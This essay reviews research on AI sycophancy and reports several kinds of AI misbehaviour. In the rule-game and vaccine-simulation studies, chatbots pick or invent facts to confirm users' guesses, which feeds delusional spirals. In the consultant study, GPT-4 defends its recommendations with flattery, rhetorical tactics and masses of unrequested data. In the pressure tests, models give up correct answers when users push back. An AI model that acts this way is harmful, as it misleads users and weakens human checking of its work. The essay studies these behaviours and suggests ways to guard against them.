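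In the random group, 16.1% of people never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. The random sets may have confused some people into giving up, and counting only those who stayed would then make the group look more successful than it was. But the uneven drop-out can't explain the main results. If everyone who left the random group had failed to find the rule, its discovery rate would still be about 25%, and if none of them had changed their confidence, the average fall in confidence would be about 48 points.

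The choice of evidence made the difference, as in Rathje and colleagues' experiments on political opinions. Praise doesn't seem to have been the problem, because the agreeable AI did no worse than the default.

It's unclear why an AI with no special instructions would choose such unhelpful examples. Batista and Griffiths suggest that it may have treated each guess as a request for supporting examples, or that training on approval had taught it to agree. Another possibility is that language models test ideas much as Wason's students did. *Failing to Falsify* (2026), a study of confirmation bias in models playing a version of the game, describes a model that guesses that the last two numbers are equal, then tries 2-4-4 and 4-6-6, both of which fit the guess. If that habit is the cause, training a model to be less deferential might not remove it.

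### Why a perfect reasoner goes wrong

Batista and Griffiths argue that none of this requires any bias in the user. Call the first example d₀, and let p(h | d₀) be the probability that a user gives to rule h after seeing it. She states a guess, g, and the AI shows her a second example, d₁. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, gives her new probability:

p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀) / Σₖ p(d₁ | k) × p(k | d₀)

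Here p(d₁ | h) is the chance of seeing that example if h is the rule, and the sum runs over every rule k she considers possible.

An unbiased AI ignores g and draws its examples from the true rule. After each example d, she multiplies her belief in each rule h by p(d | h). Over many examples, the rule that best matches the true one gains most. If the true rule is among those she is considering, her belief in it approaches 100%.

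A sycophantic AI draws its examples from g instead. She doesn't know this, so she makes the same calculation, and her belief in whichever rule she guessed approaches 100%.

Batista and Griffiths also show that a population of such users learns nothing on average. Suppose each user guesses a rule at random, with probability equal to her belief in it. Across all users, the chance that the AI shows d₁ is then the sum over g of p(d₁ | g) × p(g | d₀). This sum is also the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel. The average belief in h is therefore p(h | d₀), the same as before anyone consulted the AI.

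For example, suppose the game uses only the numbers from 1 to 20, and the user considers two rules. "Rises by two" allows 16 sets, from 1-3-5 to 16-18-20. "All even" allows 1,000, because each of the three places can hold any of ten even numbers. If every permitted set is equally likely, she has a 1 in 16 chance of seeing 2-4-6 under the first rule and a 1 in 1,000 chance under the second. Seeing it therefore multiplies the odds of "rises by two" over "all even" by 1,000/16, or 62.5.

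| | Odds for "rises by two" | Belief in it |
|---|---|---|
| Before any example | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| After 2-4-6 | 62.5 to 100 | 38% |
| After 8-10-12 from a confirming AI | 39 to 1 | 97.5% |

She has gone from strong doubt to near certainty about a false rule, even though her arithmetic was correct. Her only error was to assume that the AI picked 8-10-12 at random from the sets the hidden rule allows. If she had known the AI would pick a set rising by two whatever the hidden rule was, she would have learned nothing from 8-10-12 and stayed at 38%. A random even set would almost certainly have disproved her rule, because only eight of the 1,000 even sets rise by two.

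Now take 100 users who are all 38% sure that the rule is "rises by two". About 38 guess "rises by two", and the AI's next example makes them about 98% sure of it. The other 62 guess "all even", and their average belief in "rises by two" drops below 1%. The group's average is still about 38%, but nearly everyone is now close to certain about whether the rule is "rises by two".

This depends on people guessing in proportion to their beliefs. If all 100 stated the rule they thought more probable, they would all say "all even", and the same AI would lead them to the truth. Real players would fare worse, since "up by two" was by far the most common first answer among Wason's students. The argument also assumes that users don't suspect the AI, whereas people in Conlon and Schwardmann's economic experiment may have discounted some of the AI's slant.

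### Why contradiction did worse than random examples

People who saw sets the AI had chosen to disconfirm their guesses found the rule only half as often as those who saw random sets, even though one might expect disconfirmation to teach them fastest. Batista and Griffiths don't report a test of this difference, but a simple calculation suggests that a gap this large would occur by chance about 1% of the time.

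The likeliest reason, I think, is that a counterexample aimed at one guess can leave similar guesses standing.

The set 2-8-14 refutes "rises by two", but its numbers still rise in equal steps. A player might then guess "rises by equal steps", drop that after seeing 2-4-10, and end with "even numbers in rising order", which is closer but still wrong. Only 120 of the 1,000 even sets in the example above are in rising order, so two random sets would show almost everyone that order doesn't matter. Confidence also fell much less with disconfirming sets than with random ones, which fits the idea that disconfirming sets contradict fewer of people's assumptions.

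Trying varied sets helps in Wason's original game too. According to *Dual-goal facilitation in Wason's 2–4–6 task*, about 20% of people usually solve it, but over 60% do when they have to find two complementary rules, one for the sets that fit and one for the rest. People looking for two rules also tend to try more varied sets.

The disconfirming AI had a second disadvantage. It had to counter the person's guess with a set of numbers that fit the hidden rule but not the guess, which was impossible once the person had correctly guessed "all even". If the AI made that guess look wrong, the person might have abandoned the correct answer. Any devil's advocate has the same problem when the group is already right.

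### Spirals of false belief

The game lasted about five minutes and involved numbers that no one had a stake in. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to long conversations that end in delusion. It cites Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who came to believe within weeks of using a chatbot that he was "trapped in a false universe". The Human Line Project, a support group, has documented almost 300 such cases.

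Their model is a computer simulation in which a user wants to know whether vaccines are safe. She starts at 50%, and in this simulated world they are safe. In each of 100 rounds:

- She states an opinion, picked at random in proportion to her current belief.
- The chatbot looks at two facts, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing the other way.
- It tells her about one of them. An impartial reply reports one at random, while a sycophantic reply says whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if that means making it up.
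- She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies and ran 10,000 conversations at each level. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous. Each reported fact multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5 (0.6/0.4), so reaching 99% takes 12 more facts against vaccines than for them. This happened by chance in less than 1% of conversations with an impartial chatbot, but in half of those with a completely sycophantic one, because it amplified whichever opinion she happened to voice early on. Making even 10% of replies sycophantic raised the rate significantly.

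Made-up evidence explains only part of the spirals. A chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also caused spirals, but fewer at every level.

### Truthful chatbots and warned users

Chandra and colleagues then tested two remedies. The first was to restrict the chatbot to true facts. This made spirals rarer but didn't prevent them, since the chatbot could still choose which of its two facts to mention. If the user says vaccines are dangerous, it can find a true fact that supports her unless both facts point the other way, which happens 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). So it can support her 64% of the time, compared with 40% for an impartial chatbot. Once she is nearly sure of the falsehood, she will hear more true facts for it than against it if more than about 42% of replies are sycophantic. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) presents a different model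 with a similar tipping point and one stable state on each side of it.

The second remedy was to warn the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic. She did not know how often it was, so she estimated this from its replies while also learning about vaccines. Spirals became much rarer, but they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. They declined when the share was higher, because she noticed the flattery and stopped trusting the chatbot.

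Oddly, combining the remedies worked less well than the warning alone. A warned user spiralled more often with the truthful chatbot than with the one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selective truths are harder to recognise as flattery than inventions are.

But the warned user's remaining risk is small. Her assumptions about the chatbot are correct, so her confidence is well calibrated. Averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she considers possible, she can reach 99% confidence in the falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations. Chandra and colleagues reply that small increases matter when a billion people use chatbots. The one-in-two figure applies to the user who trusts the chatbot completely. Her calculations are correct but start from a false assumption, like those of the player who thinks that 8-10-12 was a random draw.

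Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, reran the model and found that warning users cut the rate of false certainty from about 45% to almost zero at a high level of sycophancy. But when users then talked to a friend who trusted them, warned users affected the friend's beliefs 85% to 95% as much as unwarned users did. Konigsberg calls this contagion and concludes that vigilance protects the user but no one else. The measure may exaggerate the danger, because it compares the friend's final belief with what it would have been if the user had talked to an impartial chatbot. It therefore also counts cases in which a warned user learned nothing and had nothing useful to pass on.

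### Does the model describe real people?

The starting point of 50% is hard to defend for the cases that prompted the research. Few people start out thinking there is an even chance that they live in a false universe. Someone who gave the idea one chance in a million would need 46 more facts for it than against it, instead of 12. She would also almost never voice it, so a sycophantic chatbot would keep agreeing that the universe is real. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger initial belief in the truth makes spirals rarer. Their model therefore better explains how someone might reach the wrong answer to an open question than where outlandish beliefs come from.

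It is also uncertain how sycophantic real chatbots are in the model's sense. Chandra and colleagues take a rough estimate of 50% to 70% from tests by Fanous and colleagues. Batista and Griffiths report that those tests found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases, but that models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7%. Neither figure measures how often a chatbot selects facts to suit its user.

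*Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) objects that such models leave out every influence on the user except the chatbot. A real user has friends, newspapers and a doctor, and any of them might interrupt the spiral. This also weakens the claim by Chandra and colleagues that an ideal reasoner sets an upper limit on how well people can resist. Someone who forgets half of what the chatbot tells her, or gets bored and talks to her sister instead, may be safer than a perfect Bayesian who believes every reply. However, Torres kept spiralling even after he came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him.

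Real conversations offer a partial check. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A language model labelled 15% of the users' messages and 29% of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion. A statistical model in which each side's earlier messages helped to predict the other's later ones fitted the logs much better than one in which chatbots only echoed their users.

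That supports the idea of a feedback loop, but it can't establish that the chatbots caused the delusions. Something outside the conversation, such as a worsening illness, could have affected both sides of it. Also, most of the logs came from a support group for people who felt chatbots had harmed them, so they can't show how often this happens in ordinary conversations.

The simulation also omits an effect seen in the logs, the influence of a chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. Mehta and colleagues found that this influence was the largest over time. Users had a strong but brief effect on chatbots, while chatbots had a weaker but longer-lasting effect on users. The simulated chatbot responds only to the user's latest opinion, so it would change sides as soon as she expressed a doubt, whereas a real one may stay in line with what it has already said.

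## People who challenge the AI: models that give way and models that dig in

The simulated user in the model of delusional spirals never tells the chatbot that it is wrong. Real users often do, and many companies rely on a person who checks the AI's work as their main safeguard against its mistakes. That safeguard works only if an objection leads the model to correct its wrong answers and keep its right ones. Researchers have found that some models defend a poor answer at ever greater length, while others drop a good one as soon as somebody doubts it.

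### Consultants who questioned GPT-4

*How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* (Walsh) describes a study by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports 244 consultants, a figure that may include people who never questioned GPT-4's answers.

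When consultants asked for a justification or pointed out an inconsistency, GPT-4 kept its recommendation and argued harder for it, a pattern the researchers call "persuasion bombing". At first it added statistics and analysis that supported its conclusion. If the consultants persisted, it apologised, complimented them and promised to be thorough and transparent, but kept its conclusion. When questioned further, it used a wider mix of tactics, including claiming credibility, restating its logic and trying to build rapport.

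GPT-4 often conceded details. It admitted errors but called them minor, and it told consultants things like "You are correct in your assessment". In one reply it apologised for the confusion, then noted that the consultant hadn't supplied any financial data. A reply could therefore sound sycophantic without changing the recommendation.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that GPT-4 sent consultants large amounts of data and analysis they hadn't asked for, which could overwhelm them. This is plausible, since Hackenburg and colleagues traced AI's advantage over expert persuaders to how much information it supplies and how fast. A consultant who questions one figure and receives a page of new ones has more to check than before.

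Downes (2026) objects that GPT-4 is a model from 2023 and doubts that the task has a correct answer. He says a business student might also defend her approach against a professor's judgement.

His doubt about the task is the more serious objection. A good analyst with a sound recommendation would give more reasons when asked to justify it. Walsh writes that GPT-4 pushed its suggestions even when they were wrong, so the researchers evidently had a right answer in mind. But to show that GPT-4 was digging in, they would need to compare its responses when it was right with those when it was wrong, and Walsh mentions no such comparison. The consultants also chose their own objections, some of which may have been weak.

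### "Are you sure?"

Most earlier research had instead found that models gave way too easily. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) reviews experiments from 2023 in which Laban and colleagues found that asking "Are you sure?" was enough to make models change their answers, which lowered their accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT often couldn't defend a correct answer against an invalid argument. Huang and colleagues reported soon afterwards that models rarely improved their reasoning when they tried to correct it without outside feedback.

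Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked whether AI agents make this worse. Agents work through a task in many steps and may stop for a user's comments, so they have more chances to give in. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek judged whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They changed between 4% and 11% of their answers when the user asked whether they were sure and told them to reconsider, and between 15.5% and 34% when the user claimed the opposite of their answer.

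On average, 19.4% of all answers went from right to wrong after the user claimed the opposite, and 6.1% went from wrong to right. Some of that difference arose because the models started with more right answers than wrong ones. They abandoned about 32% of their initially right answers and corrected about 15% of their initially wrong ones. Models that reason at length before answering did not resist the user's claims significantly better than the others.

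The study's evidence for its title is weaker than these numbers suggest. None of the models planned anything or used a tool, so the "agentic scaffolding" was only an extra message or two. The figures are also inconsistent. Losing 19.4% of answers and gaining 6.1% should lower accuracy by about 13 percentage points, but Jittham reports an average drop of 6.3. Accuracy probably did fall, since both figures show a loss, but the size of the drop is unreliable.

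### Both failures in one model

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, found that the same model can be too stubborn and too easily swayed. They asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, which of two latitudes was a given city's. They then showed Gemma advice from a fictional second AI, along with that AI's stated accuracy, and asked for a final answer. The researchers controlled whether the advice agreed with Gemma's first answer and set the stated accuracy between 50% and 100%.

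In half of the trials the conversation included Gemma's first answer, and in the other half the researchers hid it. They couldn't have done this with people, who remember what they said. When the advice contradicted its first answer, Gemma switched 85% of the time if that answer was hidden and 39% of the time if it was visible. Showing the answer raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, although it added no new information. The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to a different model.

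Gemma also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted its answer. Suppose it is 80% sure of its answer, and an adviser that is right 70% of the time disagrees. Under Bayes' rule, Gemma should divide its odds of 4 to 1 by 0.7/0.3, which lowers its confidence by 17 points, to 63%. For this example, the table applies the average errors that Kumaran and colleagues measured.

| | Ideal reasoner | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
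|---|---|---|---|
| Weight given to the advice, relative to the ideal | 1 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Fall in confidence due to the advice | 17 points | 43 points | 34 points |
| Boost from seeing its own answer | – | – | 21 points |
| Final confidence in the first answer | 63% | 37% | 67% |

Gemma would switch if its answer were hidden. When its answer is visible, the two errors roughly cancel and it ends up close to the ideal, though for poor reasons. Advice that agreed with Gemma had about the right effect, so it didn't show the confirmation bias that people do.

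When its first answer was hidden, Gemma usually switched after an adviser with 50% accuracy disagreed, unless it had started out at least 77% sure. On a question with two options, 50% accuracy is no better than chance, so the advice was worthless.

GPT-4o showed both tendencies. OpenAI's o1-preview also stuck to answers it could see, but the researchers couldn't test whether it overweighted criticism because they had no access to its internal probabilities.

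In an ordinary chat, the model's earlier replies are always part of its input. That may help explain why GPT-4 kept its recommendation when the consultants objected, since it had already written a good deal of analysis by then. The comparison with Gemma is loose, because Gemma's critic was supposedly another AI with a known record, while the consultants were people whose reliability GPT-4 could not judge.

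### Doubting an answer and offering another

A person can object to an AI's answer by saying it is wrong, proposing a different one, or doing both. Earlier experiments usually mixed these kinds of objection, but Tran separated them. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 200 trivia questions and got 119 right. Tran then continued each conversation from its first answer in several different ways.

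| The user's next message | Right answers lost (of 119) | Wrong answers repaired (of 81) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 5 | 0 |
| Says the answer is wrong | 71 | 12 |
| States the right answer | 10 | 57 |
| Says the answer is wrong and gives the right one | 15 | 65 |
| States a wrong answer | 77 | 1 |
| Says the answer is wrong and gives a wrong one | 30 | 0 |

The right answers "lost" after the user supplied the right one are mostly artefacts of the automatic scoring.

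When the user objected without giving reasons, the model changed 60% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 15% of its wrong ones. Anyone who objected to every answer and accepted the reply would have seen accuracy fall from 59.5% to 30%. Tran compares the effect to added randomness, since the objection makes the model more likely to change its answer without indicating which answer is better.

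The model often changed its answer when the user named one, whether or not the user was right. When the user simply stated the right answer, the model adopted it in 70% of the cases where it had been wrong. When the user stated a wrong answer, the model abandoned 65% of its correct answers. Tone mattered much less than naming an answer. Suggesting the right answer with "I think it's" corrected about as many errors as stating it bluntly, while "I think you might be off" corrected very few. Oddly, a wrong answer made the model abandon more correct answers when the user didn't also say the model was wrong.

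Tran repeated the main comparisons with other open models and other sets of questions. In every full-size test, a challenge that included the right answer corrected at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing did.

These results explain much of the conflict between the studies. The consultants mostly probed GPT-4's reasoning, which gave it no alternative answer to adopt. Tran's model also kept all 81 of its errors when asked to answer again. In Jittham's experiment, the user always named the opposite verdict, and models gave way far more often than when the user only asked whether they were sure.

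It is still unclear why a bare "that's wrong" strongly swayed Tran's model, while GPT-4 held its position through repeated objections. GPT-4 is much larger, which may make it steadier. The kind of answer could also matter, because a model can change a name or a date in a word, but a recommendation depends on all the analysis already in the conversation. None of these experiments varied model size and the kind of answer together, so these explanations are guesses.

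### Yielding and updating as two rates

If models yield to objections for bad reasons and good ones, a single count of changed answers can't show whether a model handles criticism well. Ma and colleagues therefore measure two rates:

- The rate of unsupported yielding is the share of initially right answers that a model abandons when a user objects without giving evidence.
- The rate of rational updating is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects when given evidence.

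A good model has a low rate of yielding and a high rate of updating. A model that never changes its answer scores 0% on both, and one that changes its answer whenever it is challenged scores close to 100% on both.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Users object without evidence to every right answer and supply evidence against every wrong one. After training the model to resist pressure, the developers repeat the test.

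| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers abandoned | 18 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
| Rate of unsupported yielding | 30% | 10% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 24 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Rate of rational updating | 60% | 20% |
| Right answers at the end | 66 | 62 |

The training preserved 12 right answers but prevented 16 corrections, so the model ends up less accurate. A developer who measured only how often the model yields would think the training had worked, because that rate fell by two-thirds. The balance would be different if users objected to right answers more often than they brought evidence against wrong ones.

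### Training models to stand firm

Ma and colleagues found this trade-off in four small open models, which they tested on common misconceptions, obscure facts, algebra problems and fact-checking. To apply pressure, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. The evidence was a reference note, such as a Wikipedia passage or a worked solution.

| Average before training | Unsupported yielding | Updating, reference note | Updating, same note as the user's opinion |
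|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 61% | 54% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74% | 64% | 56% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 50% | 60% | 45% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17% | 54% | 40% |

The two Llama models were more likely to drop a right answer because of a user's unsupported suggestion than to correct a wrong one because of a reference note. All four models were also less influenced by the note when the user presented it as her own opinion, even though the content was identical.

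The researchers then trained each model on pairs of replies to prefer the one that kept a correct answer under pressure. Yielding fell in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, but in nine of those 12, at least one measure of updating fell too. The worst case was Llama 3.1 on fact-checking, where yielding fell by 32.9 percentage points, while updating fell by 53.7 points with a reference note and by 48.9 points with the user's version of that note. Its accuracy before any feedback also fell by 7.1 points.

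The problem was less uniform than the count of nine suggests. The nine include a case in which updating rose by 5 points on one measure and fell by 1.2 on the other. On obscure facts, Llama 3.1 became 41.9 points less likely to yield and about 10 points more likely to accept evidence, which is what a developer would want. Training made Qwen3, which had rarely yielded before, yield more often on all four question sets.

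Teaching models to accept evidence could cause the reverse problem. On algebra, it made Llama 3.1 more likely to update, by 15 points, but also more likely to yield, by 11.7 points. Training on both goals together worked better, but in seven of the 16 combinations the two still did not both improve.

One reason may be that yielding and updating use many of the same parts of a model. For each behaviour, Ma and colleagues listed the 50 neurons (small computing units) that contributed most on the questions about misconceptions. Depending on the model, 32 to 45 neurons were on both lists. The researchers also adjusted the models' internal activity. When they designed the adjustments to keep the two behaviours apart, ten of 36 attempts improved updating while reducing or holding down yielding, compared with five of 36 when they did not.

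*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested models against both misleading and corrective persuasion, and reported a trend towards sycophancy in newer models. Developers who test for only one kind of persuasion can easily improve how a model responds to it while making its response to the other worse, without noticing.

### Deference to whatever the prompt asserts

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* explains the trade-off by arguing that much sycophancy about facts arises because models tend to revise their answers towards whatever the prompt asserts, whether or not it is the user's opinion. Models that adopt the majority's answer in a group discussion may be showing the same tendency.

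The researchers tested this on two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, and on two of Anthropic's Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They took multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly and added a claim supporting the wrong option that another model found most plausible. They then varied who supported that option.

Experts, reference works and lookup tools swayed the models far more than the user did. The models followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better track record. When the user backed one wrong option and a credible source backed another, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's option. But models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

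The researchers also tested whether the models were trying to please the user. They told a model either that the user would see its answer or that only an independent grader would. A wrong suggestion from the user had about the same effect in both cases. This is evidence against the idea that models strategically flatter a particular reader, but training on approval could still be a cause, because a model that learned to agree in training might keep doing so when there is nobody to please.

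Models that resisted the user's suggestions also tended to resist suggestions from other sources. In a test that included questions the models had first got wrong, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, the rates were 27% for Opus 5 and 98% for Sonnet 5. Instructions not to be sycophantic mentioned only the user, but they also made models less likely to adopt suggestions from sources described as reliable. The reductions for users and for these sources were closely correlated (0.87).

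It isn't obvious that Opus 5 behaved worse. The "expert" and the "textbook" were only descriptions that anyone could have typed into a prompt, and there is some reason for a model that can work out an answer itself to give them little weight. But half of the suggestions in this test were correct, so Opus 5 must have missed some corrections by ignoring nearly three-quarters of those from reliable sources.

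In each of two small open models, researchers set to zero the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to sycophantic replies. The models became less sycophantic, and their performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed, but they also became less willing to accept corrections from credible sources. This fits the overlap that Ma and colleagues found by a different method.

The argument applies only to factual answers. The researchers found no consistent sign that excessive praise, or siding with a user in a moral dispute, depends on the same weights. The argument therefore leaves much of the flattery in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o unexplained.

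### Which results apply to leading models

The tests on GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models are the best guide here to how current commercial systems behave, although OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. They show that wrong claims still sway such systems, and that the link between sycophancy and useful updating isn't confined to small models. Naveed and Fain's tests of GPT-5.4-mini under pressure from a simulated user are consistent with these findings.

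The evidence on other points comes from older or smaller models. Randazzo and colleagues studied GPT-4, and Jittham's newest models date from 2025. Tran tested open models with at most 32 billion weights on short factual questions and did not prompt them to reason step by step. A leading model would probably abandon far fewer right answers after an empty objection than Qwen2.5-7B did. Ma and colleagues retrained only small models, and commercial developers have more data and better methods for teaching a model to tell pressure from evidence. Leading models do not necessarily behave alike, since Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 differ greatly even though they come from the same company.

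### Checking an AI's answer

Asking an AI "Are you sure?" is a poor way to check its answer. The model may drop a correct answer or defend a wrong one. Asking for more justification has a similar weakness, because a model can justify a wrong answer as readily as a right one.

Bringing evidence helps more, provided it settles the question. Tran took errors that four open models had repeated when asked again, and added one sentence from a reference document to each conversation. The models corrected 67% to 76% of these errors when the sentence contained the answer, but only 2% to 12% when it didn't. Sentences without the answer also spoiled 22% to 70% of the answers the models had gotten right. Pasting in a loosely related article and asking the model to think again could therefore leave a user worse off.

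Starting a new chat is not an independent check either. With Qwen2.5-7B, it repaired none of the 81 persistent errors, partly because Tran had the model choose the most probable word at every step, so the same question tended to get the same answer. Commercial chatbots usually add some randomness, so asking several times may reveal that a model is unsure, but it won't expose a mistake the model makes every time. Giving Qwen the option to abstain didn't solve the problem, because it declined to answer 62% of the questions it had got right as well as 94% of those it had got wrong.

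Walsh passes on the researchers' advice to check facts outside the chat and to ask for neutral, academic replies. A neutral style may make the replies less forceful, but it won't make a weak argument stronger. The researchers also suggest that companies run separate "judge agents" to criticise an AI's output. Elasky and colleagues found that such a critic has to be good at telling right answers from wrong ones. It may also share the AI's errors if both are built on the same model.

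Suppose an AI tells an analyst that a company's sales grew by 12%, but she remembers 8%. If she types "I think it's 8%" and the AI agrees, she has learned very little, because it might also have agreed with 6%. If it insists on 12% and adds three paragraphs of reasons, she hasn't learned much more. She can settle the question by checking the company's accounts, whether or not the AI agrees.
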